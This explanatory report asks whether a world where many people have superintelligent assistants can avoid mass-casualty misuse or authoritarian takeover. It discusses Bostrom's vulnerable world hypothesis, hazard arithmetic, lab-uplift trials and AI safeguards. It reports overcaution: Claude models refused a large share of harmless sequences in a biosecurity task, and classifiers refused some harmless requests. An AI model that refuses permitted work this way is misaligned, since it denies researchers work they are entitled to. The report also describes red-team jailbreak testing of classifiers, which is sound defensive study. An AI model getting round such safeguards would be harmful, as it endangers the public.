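# Can a world with widely available superintelligent assistants be made stable?

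## What distributed access means and what would count as stable

A superintelligent assistant is an AI system that far outperforms human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks and carries out its user's requests. Nobody has built one yet. If someone does, and sells it the way AI companies sell their current products, a very large number of people will have that level of help with chemistry, programming, persuasion or military planning. Most of them will want ordinary things, but a few may want to kill on a large scale or take power over everyone else, and an assistant that does whatever its user asks would help them too. It is an open question whether such a world could last, and whether it could do so without an authority strong enough to control everyone in it.

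### Assistants and access

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, uses a similar notion. His *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) reserves the term "artificial superintelligence" for a system that can quickly learn to do far better than an intelligent person at nearly all intellectual tasks people do. The comparison covers only tasks where "better" has a reasonably definite meaning and humans are not already close to the ceiling, which excludes noughts and crosses and leaves poetry a grey area. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, instead describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can do whatever a person working remotely can do with a keyboard, a microphone and an internet connection. The difference hardly matters for the danger from users, because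 on either definition people could get help that once required a team of rare specialists.

Access is distributed when very many people and organisations can each direct a superintelligent assistant for their own ends. They need not own the assistant, and some may have better assistants than others. Someone who rents an assistant from a company has access, and so does someone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that training sets and that determine its behaviour) are public, so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. A company can close a renter's account or change what its model refuses to do, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied. This difference matters more as the gap between the best open and the best closed models narrows.

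Wide access to weaker systems already exists. OpenAI told reporters on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying ones, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The company also said that its personal agents, which run all the time and act without prompting, now come with the $20-a-month plan. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that the service passed 1 billion weekly users in August and had 1.2 billion by late September. All these user counts are OpenAI's own. Use is very uneven across countries. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts under a mandate from governments, puts it above half the population in some countries and probably below 10 per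 cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

None of these systems is a superintelligent assistant. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues called the abilities of the leading systems "jagged" because the systems answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count the objects in a picture or to recover from a small mistake in a long piece of work. Such examples go out of date quickly, but superintelligence means outdoing experts at nearly everything, which is a much stronger condition than outdoing them at some things. The user figures do show that the channels for distributing such an assistant already exist. A company that put a far stronger model into a service of this size could offer it to a billion people without finding any new customers.

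### Why obedience does not remove the danger

The definition's working assumption is that assistants obey their users, so the danger comes from what users ask for. Systems that pursue their own aims against the wishes of the people running them are a separate danger. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction, classifying loss of control as a malfunction, separate from malicious use.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compares powerful AI to a new country whose inhabitants work far faster than humans. If they follow instructions, they are mercenaries, and the worry is who hires them. Nielsen similarly argues that an entirely obedient system could do great damage if it served Vladimir Putin or Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult.

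Nielsen later took the argument further in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He holds that the crucial issue is how much destructive power the systems confer, whoever controls them. He also argues that research into making AI do what people want makes it a better product, and so brings the dangerous capabilities closer. He reports considerable resistance to this view from people who regard such research as the main task. Without settling that dispute, one can still accept the narrower claim that a perfectly obedient assistant is exactly as safe as the person using it.

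The assumption describes an assistant before anyone has added safeguards. If an assistant refuses certain requests, its provider has deliberately made it less obedient. Deciding which requests it should refuse is hard because so much knowledge is dual use, meaning that it serves both helpful and harmful ends. Nielsen's example is quantum mechanics, which helped to produce much of modern molecular biology, materials science and semiconductors, but also nuclear weapons. He says that we could not have had the benefits without the weapons. As a historical claim that may be too strong, since governments could in principle have agreed not to build the weapons. But the same physics explains both transistors and fission, so an assistant that understands it well enough to be useful understands both.

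### Two ways of being unstable

In this report, a world is stable if access remains distributed and the yearly chance of civilisational devastation is low enough that the cumulative chance stays small over many decades. This yearly chance is a hazard rate, meaning the chance that a given disaster happens in a year if it has not happened yet. The definition covers decades because a rate that looks tolerable for one year can create an intolerable risk over a century.

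A world with widely available superintelligent assistants can fail in two ways. One or more people may use their assistants to devastate civilisation, or one actor or group may defeat the others and end distributed access by ruling over them. Amodei lists both among his main risks, with small actors gaining biological and cyber weapons and large actors using AI to build a global totalitarian regime. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought on which the second outcome is close to the default. On that view, if states race to build advanced AI, the leading superpower will eventually be able to neutralise its adversaries quickly and with few losses of its own, and will then maintain a world order that nobody can challenge.

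That prediction assumes that attack beats defence in nearly every field, so that a lead of months is permanently decisive. A reader replying to the online essay *If we solve alignment do we die anyway* thought biotechnology came closest to favouring attack this strongly, but was much less convinced that whoever moves first essentially wins in every other field. If the reader is right, one AI-equipped party is less likely to seize power suddenly than the school supposes. That would not make the collapse of access unlikely overall, because it could also happen more slowly. People frightened of devastation may give an authority the power to prevent it, and the authority may never give that power back.

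So a remedy for one failure can cause the other. Nielsen writes that unless a single organisation with an obedient superintelligence rises to totalitarian dominance, other parties will build their own superintelligences, their aims will conflict, and almost none of the institutions that could manage the conflict exist today.

Some outcomes don't fit neatly into either failure. A government might keep the strongest AI to itself and still answer to voters and courts. Its citizens would be neither dead nor enslaved, but access would no longer be distributed, so this would not count as stability by the definition above, though it might be worth accepting.

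### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The fear that a few people could destroy civilisation is older than modern chatbots, and its best-known statement, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), is not mainly about AI. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. He says most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (moderately harmful, or mixed). He thinks it is luck that nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

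Bostrom illustrates his point with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both difficult and expensive to make. In his version, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government that understood the danger would have to shut down university physics without saying why, and the secret would leak anyway. It might then try to confiscate the world's glass and batteries. In this scenario, which he calls optimistic, Bostrom expects that many cities would be destroyed before such measures took effect.

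The hypothesis generalises from the story. If technology keeps developing, it says, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That is his name for the present order, and it has three features:

1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
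2. Limited global governance. No reliable mechanism exists for solving problems of coordination between states, above all when vital security interests are at stake.
3. Diverse motives. Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. The first figure is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War, as a share of world population. For comparison with the second, he estimates that the Great Depression cut world output by no more than 15 per cent, with most of the loss recovered in a few years. He sets the threshold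 below extinction because he wants to know when the consequences of carrying on as now would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic change, and something well short of extinction would be. A world could still count as stable after a pandemic that killed 500 million people, unless the pandemic also caused a fall in GDP that met the threshold.

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by who does the damage. In the glass-and-battery story, individuals do it, because destruction has become too easy. In other cases, a few powerful states have the means and a strong incentive to strike first, or a great many people each do a little harm that adds up, as in a much worse version of global warming. Some technology might also carry a hidden risk that sets off a disaster nobody intended. Widely available assistants bear most directly on the first case. Nielsen argues that superintelligence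 may hasten the day when an ordinary person or small group can cause catastrophic harm, because it would speed up discovery in general, including dangerous discoveries. He concedes that science depends on slow observation of the world as well as on intelligence, and expects some bottlenecks to remain.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Humanity's survival so far does little to settle the question, because people can survive a dangerous period by luck. Bostrom cites one estimate that put the chance of the United States and the Soviet Union avoiding nuclear war below 50 per cent, and notes that the security scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the danger very low throughout. Both views are consistent with the fact that no nuclear war happened. Nielsen expects people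 to find cheap and easy ways of causing catastrophe if discovery continues under present institutions. He offers this as an opinion and suspects that training shapes it, since physicists and chemists have a sense of how much remains to be discovered about matter and economists mostly do not. He also points out that how dangerous a technology is depends on what else exists. A missile is less of a threat if someone has already built a working shield, so whether the world is vulnerable depends partly on what people build and in what order.

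Even if Bostrom's hypothesis is true, the world could still avoid catastrophe. He calls the world "stabilised" with respect to a vulnerability when it has left the default condition in a way that keeps the vulnerability from causing a catastrophe. He considers four ways to achieve this: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He finds limited promise in the first two and argues that the last two together would deal with most vulnerabilities. His version of preventive policing relies on surveillance of everyone.

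His "stabilised" is a weaker term than "stable" as defined above. For the purposes of the hypothesis, he says, it would be enough in theory for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a scheme on the rest of the world in an emergency. He sets aside whether this would be desirable. Under the stricter definition, a world that avoided devastation this way but lost distributed access would still not be stable.

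### Patches, constraints and control

Proposals for avoiding both failures differ mainly in whom they bind. Vans make a homely comparison.

A patch is a safeguard that one provider adds to its own assistant against harms the provider has listed. It is like a speed limiter that a van hire firm fits to its own vans. The limiter deals with speeding in those vans, but it doesn't stop a driver from steering into a crowd at low speed, and a customer who dislikes it can hire from another firm.

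A systematic constraint is a limit that holds for every system of a given kind, whoever builds or runs it, like a law that requires a speed limiter on every van in the country. Users can't avoid the limit by switching to another provider, but enforcing it requires someone to be able to inspect every such system, including privately run ones.

Authoritarian control is rule by a body that can watch, overrule or disarm everyone else and that nobody can effectively check. An example would be a traffic authority that tracks every vehicle, can cut any engine remotely, exempts its own cars and answers to no court. Ordinary police don't meet this definition because a driver they stop can take them before a judge. Much of the difficulty lies in the cases between accountable inspection and authoritarian control, because enforcing a limit on everybody takes some of the same powers that a tyrant would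 want.

Another option is to build defences in the outside world, as bollards round a market square protect it without restricting vans. Against biological attack, Bostrom mentions monitoring for outbreaks and better air filtration, along with measures closer to the source, such as background checks on laboratory staff and stricter checks on customers in the biotechnology trade. He calls this "patching up" particular domains, a looser use of the word than the one above, and warns that the protection would cover only some scenarios and might be temporary.

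## Why a few destructive users could endanger everyone

Most plans for controlling superintelligent assistants respond to the same argument. In a very large population, a few people want to kill on a huge scale. Most of them can't do it today because they don't know how, and the people who do know how seldom want to. A superintelligent assistant would give the missing knowledge to anyone who asked. If a cheap means of mass destruction exists, and if lack of knowledge is the main thing stopping destructive people from using it, one of them will eventually use it. Most of the disagreement is about whether those two conditions hold.

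### How easy an attack has to be

In Bostrom's story, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom thinks it would still be formidably hard for one person to destroy the world, because they would have to build hundreds of bombs and carry them to hundreds of cities without getting caught. He counts the story as a case of devastation because he expects hundreds of different people to each destroy a city. They might act out of ideological hatred, for revenge, as part of an extortion plot, because of delusions, or just to see what would happen. After the first explosion, everyone would also know that it could be done.

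"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" defines a Type-1 vulnerability as a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely under the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which preventive policing and global governance are weak and people's motives vary widely. The danger comes from the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would act to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. The more damage one attack does, the harder it can be to carry out while still leaving civilisation vulnerable.

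Bostrom uses hypothetical weapons to show that the danger to civilisation depends on both how hard a weapon is to make and how destructive it is. If anybody could make a portable hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, civilisation would clearly be vulnerable. If it took five semi-skilled people a year to make one bulky device of a few kilotons, civilisation might not be. Most cities would probably escape, although a rich terrorist organisation would become much more dangerous. But if the same five people could spend that year making a biological agent that would kill billions once released, Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably not last more than a few years, because only one group anywhere would have to succeed.

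Assistants can make an existing weapon easier to build. Work that takes a skilled team a year might take one person with an assistant a few months. A technology that had been safe because it was difficult would then become a Type-1 vulnerability, even though the technology itself had not changed.

### Knowledge that serves both ends

If Nielsen is right that deep understanding is always dual use, developers can't build an assistant that understands medicine and engineering but not weapons. Only its safeguards would then keep users from getting the dangerous knowledge. In an earlier essay, *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) argues that whoever can make one artificial John von Neumann (the mathematician who worked on the first atomic bombs) can make an army of them, and that some may work for people who should not have them.

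Nielsen most fears a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and able to kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows of one, but he thinks superintelligence might find recipes that humans never would.

The dual-use argument makes it likely that a capable assistant could help with mass destruction, but it doesn't show that a recipe for ruin exists, and nuclear history gives some reason to doubt that one does. Universities have taught the relevant physics for decades, yet Bostrom counts only nine states with nuclear weapons and no non-state group believed ever to have had one. Nielsen himself reports that Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, said there was a very simple way to make a bomb. Taylor's remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody built them, perhaps because fissile material was still too hard to get after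 the knowledge had spread.

Nielsen also warns pessimists, himself included, that people easily confuse not knowing of a solution with there being none. He drew this lesson from growing up expecting disasters that never came, such as famine from runaway population growth.

### Evidence that some people want it

Nielsen's main evidence of intent is the cult Aum Shinrikyo. It began in 1987 and had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them educated Japanese in their twenties and thirties, some with scientific expertise. At first its leaders only predicted an apocalypse, in which a nuclear war would kill most of humanity and members would be among the saved. After failing to gain political power in 1990, they decided to bring the apocalypse about. They ran chemical and biological weapons programmes and bought a sheep station in Australia to prospect for uranium. Nielsen cites the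 historian Charles Townshend, who writes that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people.

The Aum cult's attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands. Aum had money, scientists and several years, but fell short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation by a factor of tens of millions. The case shows that organised, educated people have worked towards the end of the world, and that such people can fail badly. Nielsen says most groups with these aims have been less competent than Aum, and that mental illness often plays a part. He worries that superintelligence will greatly increase the supply of "apocalyptic competence".

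The Aum cult alone cannot show how common the motive is, and most of its members did not know about the weapons. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. He bases this on a judgement about how much people vary, without any count of such people.

### The arithmetic

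A simple formula shows why even a tiny share matters. Suppose that N people have an assistant, that a share m of them want mass destruction, and that each of those has a chance c of causing it in a given year. There are then mN dangerous users. Each fails in a given year with probability 1 − c, and if their efforts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − c)^(mN). The yearly hazard rate is the chance that at least one succeeds:

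hazard = 1 − (1 − c)^(mN) ≈ 1 − exp(−mNc)

The approximation is good when c is small. The product mNc is the average number of successes per year.

Nobody has measured these inputs, so the numbers here are only an illustration. If there are 1 billion users (N) and one in a million is dangerous (m), there are 1,000 dangerous users. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year (c), the expected number of successes is 0.1 a year, and the chance of at least one is about 9.5 per cent a year. Over fifty years, the chance that somebody succeeds is 1 − exp(−5), which is over 99 per cent. To keep the fifty-year risk near 5 per cent, c would have to be about one in a million, a hundred times lower.

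Because the hazard depends on the product of the inputs, a hundredfold cut in either of the other two would reduce it just as much. That would mean 10 million users instead of 1 billion, or 10 dangerous users instead of 1,000. Smaller cuts achieve little. Halving the number of dangerous users would lower the yearly hazard to 4.9 per cent, but the fifty-year risk would still be about 92 per cent.

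The proposals for making such a world stable differ in which input they try to change:

| Option | Input | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Patches on individual assistants | c, for one provider's users | The assistant refuses to help, or helps less |
| Systematic constraints | c, for users of every system of a given kind | Switching to another provider no longer gets round the limit |
| Defences in the outside world | c | Attacks fail more often or do less damage |
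| Surveillance and preventive policing | c | Police stop attackers while they are still preparing |
| Restricting the strongest AI to a few hands | N | Fewer people can direct it |
| Changing people's motives | m | Fewer people want mass destruction |

The formula is for cases where one success is enough for devastation. That fits the biological agent in Bostrom's example but not the city-destroying bomb, which hundreds of people would have to use. With the numbers above, the chance of even three successes in the same year is only about 1 in 6,500. For 300 of the 1,000 dangerous users to destroy a city each, c would have to be about 30 per cent. This illustrates Bostrom's trade-off between ease and destructiveness, since a weapon that does less damage per use must be much easier to use to cause the same devastation.

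A more serious weakness is that the example treats c as known. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that no easy way to cause devastation exists, which makes c zero for everyone, and a 10 per cent chance that one exists and c is 1 in 1,000. The average c is still 1 in 10,000, but the fifty-year risk falls from 99 per cent to about 10, because if no easy way exists, all 1,000 people fail every year for the same reason. The 99 per cent figure therefore holds only for someone already sure that the world is vulnerable. Someone who thinks it probably isn't would put the risk much lower, though in this example still at twice the 5 per cent target.

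Uncertainty about the weapon is also why Bostrom expects so little from changing people's motives. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether it would take one such person, a hundred or many thousands to cause devastation, and he treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. Cutting a residual of 8,000 people to 4,000 prevents disaster only if the number required lies between those two figures. If that number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 8,000 on a logarithmic scale, the cut has about an 8 per cent chance of preventing disaster.

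The formula also leaves out users who want power and might cause devastation while fighting each other for it.

### What AI did for laboratory novices

Of the three inputs, c is the easiest to study, because researchers can give people an AI system and see how far they get. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience in the summer of 2025 and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked alone, without human guidance, on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. The virus was a safe one that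 cannot replicate by itself and that biologists generally consider simpler to build than influenza, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the organisation behind the trial.

The main test was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In an account published by METR (2026), one of the researchers says the result surprised many experts. Forecasters the team surveyed had expected 27 per cent to succeed with AI and 12 per cent without it.

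The models may still have helped, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit as well as more than a doubling. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

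Observers disagreed about why so few finished. If the cause was a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by working with their hands, then better advice might not help much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this explanation by re-examining the participants' notebooks and chat records for one of the core tasks. The original analysis had suggested that 56 people in the AI group planned correctly but only 12 of them succeeded at the bench. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had followed a faulty plan, often after wrong advice from a model. Only 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of those (41 per cent) succeeded. That rate is an upper estimate, because the people with bad plans might have failed at the bench anyway. Still, it makes the lack of manual skill look like a smaller obstacle than it first seemed. Rodriguez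 and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes.

Written tests give a different impression from the trial. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes 322 troubleshooting questions in virology. Leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took. Novices with AI help scored 28 per cent, about half the 55 to 61 per cent that the latest models scored alone. A person who doesn't know the field may ask the wrong question or fail to notice a bad answer. Such mistakes would hold back an assistant much less if it carried out a long piece of work by itself.

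The newest models still have clear limits. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked each agent to choose the next experiment. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. A one-sentence hint often showed that an agent had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it. The test is small and comes from a company that works in this area. It also scores agents against what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for an equally good alternative.

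None of these results measures c for a superintelligent assistant, which by definition would outperform experts at the planning and troubleshooting that the 2025 models got wrong. The trial is better evidence of what remains difficult even with correct advice. It may understate that difficulty, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials in secret, and worked on separate tasks that they never had to combine into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

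### Physical bottlenecks

Many biosecurity practitioners think the main obstacles to building a bioweapon are physical. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Abi Olvera argues that an attacker has to succeed at every one of a series of steps. With seven steps and a 50 per cent chance at each, the chance of completing them all is below 1 per cent. AI helps substantially with preliminary research and finding supplies, but she thinks most of the later steps depend on equipment and hands-on experience, so helping with a few steps barely changes the overall chance of success.

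Her calculation is right, but a chance just under 1 per cent is reassuring only if there are few attackers. If all 1,000 dangerous users in the illustration tried in the same year, about eight would finish a weapon. Most would presumably never try, and finishing a weapon is far short of devastating civilisation, but in the example a success rate of only 1 in 10,000 was enough to produce an intolerable risk.

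The chance of completing the series also rises steeply if every step gets easier. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, all seven succeed about 48 per cent of the time, some sixty times as often as before. An assistant better than any expert could plausibly help with every step, because even manual work involves diagnosing what went wrong. Olvera accepts in a companion piece, *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, that robots and automated laboratories could reduce the skill an attacker needs.

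The objection is much stronger when one step depends on something that advice cannot supply. If an attacker has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a vital material, no improvement elsewhere can raise the overall chance above 1 in 10,000. Fissile material has limited access to nuclear weapons in this way. Other routes to mass destruction may not have such a step, and nobody can check this for technologies that don't exist yet. Where an attack does require a scarce material, governments can make it harder to get, which is one reason to take defences outside the AI systems seriously.

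Cyberattacks require no laboratory work, so an assistant that can use a computer could carry out the whole attack. Success in a realistic computer test would therefore be a more direct indication of real-world ability than success in a biology quiz. The doubt is mainly about whether the harm would be large enough. It is hard to see how a single intrusion would kill 15 per cent of humanity, although simultaneous attacks on power and water in many countries could do enormous harm.

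### Attackers are rarely competent

David Manheim, a risk researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, says terrorism is rare because most people don't want to commit it and are busy with other things. The few who do want to commit it rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack. Olvera adds that a bomb or a gun works better than a biological weapon for almost any practical aim. Nobody can aim or time an epidemic, and a vaccination campaign to protect one's own side would reveal the plan.

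Olvera's point is a good reason to keep m small. Someone who wants revenge on an employer, or independence for a province, has no use for a weapon that kills at random. But the point applies less to people like Aum's leaders, who wanted most of humanity to die, and the hazard formula includes only people with such aims.

Competence is different, because assistants provide it. Amodei, whom Transformer also quotes, worries that rented intelligence will make malicious people of average ability capable of killing millions. Until now, few people have had both the desire to destroy and the knowledge to do it, which has kept c close to zero for nearly everyone in the apocalyptic residual. The novice trial shows that chatbots in 2025 had not yet changed this situation much. People who used the models more heavily were not detectably better at growing cells. But this was partly because the models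 performed badly on poorly written questions, and Rodriguez and colleagues find that the 2026 models handle such questions much better.

Even with an assistant, a user would have to stay determined for months, keep quiet, and do any physical work the assistant could not arrange for someone else to do. Disturbed or impulsive people may be bad at all of this. That could lower c considerably, but in the illustration c would have to fall a hundredfold.

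### Is invention a draw from an urn?

Bostrom compares inventing to pulling balls blindly from an urn. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković accepts this image for a thought experiment but thinks it is a very crude picture of real technology. He argues that because every technology grows out of earlier ones through a long process of testing and improvement, researchers should be able to map future technologies and identify the dangerous ones, Bostrom's "black balls", before anyone invents them. He compares this to car repair. A driver who knows nothing about engines might think the only remedy for a breakdown is to replace or monitor every part, whereas a mechanic knows which parts tend to fail.

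In at least one encouraging case, scientists recognised a possible black ball before anyone had made it. Biologists had been working towards mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are all mirror images of the normal ones. According to Nielsen, many of those biologists later published a warning that such organisms might spread unchecked, and publicly gave up the work.

Bostrom had already conceded part of the point by suggesting that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, and that elastic bands might connect some of them, so that drawing one pulls out others. He also imagines a crowd of prospectors grabbing at once instead of a single careful hand. His hypothesis requires only that a black ball comes out at some point, whether or not the draws are random. Even if people could tell which ball was black, they would still have to avoid drawing it.

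Keeping everyone away from dangerous technologies is harder when many people have superintelligent assistants. The mirror-life researchers could stop the work because few others were able to do it. A map of dangerous technologies would also help anyone looking for a dangerous technology. Bostrom describes this problem in his alternative history of the atomic bomb, where the physicist Leo Szilard has to ask colleagues to stop publishing. They won't listen unless he explains why, but explaining spreads the secret. Assistants might make such a map quicker to draw, but they would help every user who wanted one.

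Ćirković's other argument concerns m. He says that membership of the apocalyptic residual can change, and that researchers should ask what turns people into members. He argues that totalitarianism is a major cause. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who watches Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, and he doesn't estimate how many people repression radicalises in this way. But if the effect is real, the inputs to the formula are not independent, and harsh measures against attackers could partly undo their own benefit by creating new ones. For example, surveillance that halved c but doubled m would leave the hazard unchanged.

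## How far patches on individual assistants can go

AI companies already try to stop dangerous users by building safeguards into their assistants. In the hazard formula, these safeguards lower c, the chance that a dangerous user succeeds in a given year. Companies and governments have measured the safeguards' effectiveness against a few kinds of harm and found that they work fairly well. But a safeguard on one assistant doesn't stop a user who can get an equally good assistant without it.

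### The layers of a guarded assistant

A provider can intervene when it chooses a model's training data, trains the model how to behave, processes requests and answers, or decides who may have an account.

The provider filters the training data by removing material on a dangerous subject before training. If this works, the model has nothing dangerous to reveal on that subject. The later layers of protection are all meant to stop a model that may know something dangerous from passing it on.

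Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests and help with the rest. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same parameters as the model's knowledge, so anyone who can change the parameters can change the tendency.

Classifiers are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that score requests and answers for signs of a forbidden subject and block those that score too high. Anthropic trains its classifiers from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what its assistant may help with. Its paper *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of allowing help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A model generates sample conversations from these rules, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on the samples.

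*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, which has two stages. The first is a linear probe, which uses the many internal numbers the assistant computes while writing an answer. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the conversation is harmful. During training, the developers average the score over several consecutive word fragments so that one odd word does not get a whole answer flagged. Since the assistant has to compute the internal numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation and can screen every conversation. It passes suspicious ones to the second stage, which adds a larger classifier that reads the answer together with the question. Only this stage can refuse, so the first can raise many false alarms without disrupting users.

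Account checks and monitoring let a provider identify its customers, look for patterns across many conversations and ban people. A classifier usually judges one conversation, but account monitoring can connect what a customer asked in March with what they asked in June. Close monitoring is expensive, however. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which conversations its slower reasoning monitor should assess, and sometimes runs that monitor separately so that it doesn't delay the answer.

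### What the measurements show

Anthropic tested its first generation of classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They also increased computing use by 23.7 per cent and made the assistant refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless requests. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for weaknesses, and they found one universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most of the forbidden questions in a field. Universal jailbreaks are the most worrying kind because whoever finds one can share it, and many people can then get round the safeguard at once.

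Cunningham and colleagues then compared several designs. They asked human testers to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Per 1,000 queries |
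|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two stages, without the probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Two stages, with the probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The trend is encouraging, but the last row depends on a single vulnerability. If the newest design were no better than the first generation, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in that many queries, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. So the newest design is probably better, but these counts alone don't establish it.

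The effort needed to defeat the designs also varied. Testers found four universal jailbreaks (attacks that worked on all eight questions) for the first generation, and reported that each took an average of 27 hours. They found only one for the single-classifier design, and it took 100 hours. Nobody in the testing programme found one for the two-stage design without the probe, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Nobody found one for the newest design in more than 1,700 hours of work. Since outside experts broke its predecessor, the safest reading is that a universal jailbreak is now harder to find but may well still exist.

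Even a successful jailbreak may leave the user with a worse assistant. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreak methods on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32 per cent with the other. They don't find this very reassuring, because the large difference between the methods suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

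The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has studied more than 30 leading systems, and its safeguard testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes a large improvement, with experts needing 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading model as in another released six months earlier. Providers can make misuse much harder when they work at it, but AISI found such gains only for certain models and certain kinds of request.

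Safeguards also need less computing power than they used to. The newest classifiers add about 1 per cent to the computation an assistant requires. Anthropic ran them for a month on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. They flagged 0.05 per cent of the traffic, or one exchange in 2,000, and the company counts these flags as wrongful refusals.

The burden is heavier than that average for people whose legitimate work is close to the forbidden subjects. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which three Claude models had to perform a safety task, judging whether biological sequences were hazardous.

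| Model | Declined to assess toxins | Declined to assess harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |

Sonnet 5 refused only slightly more of the toxins than Opus 4.8, but nearly six times as many of the harmless sequences. At least in this test, being stricter didn't make the model proportionately safer.

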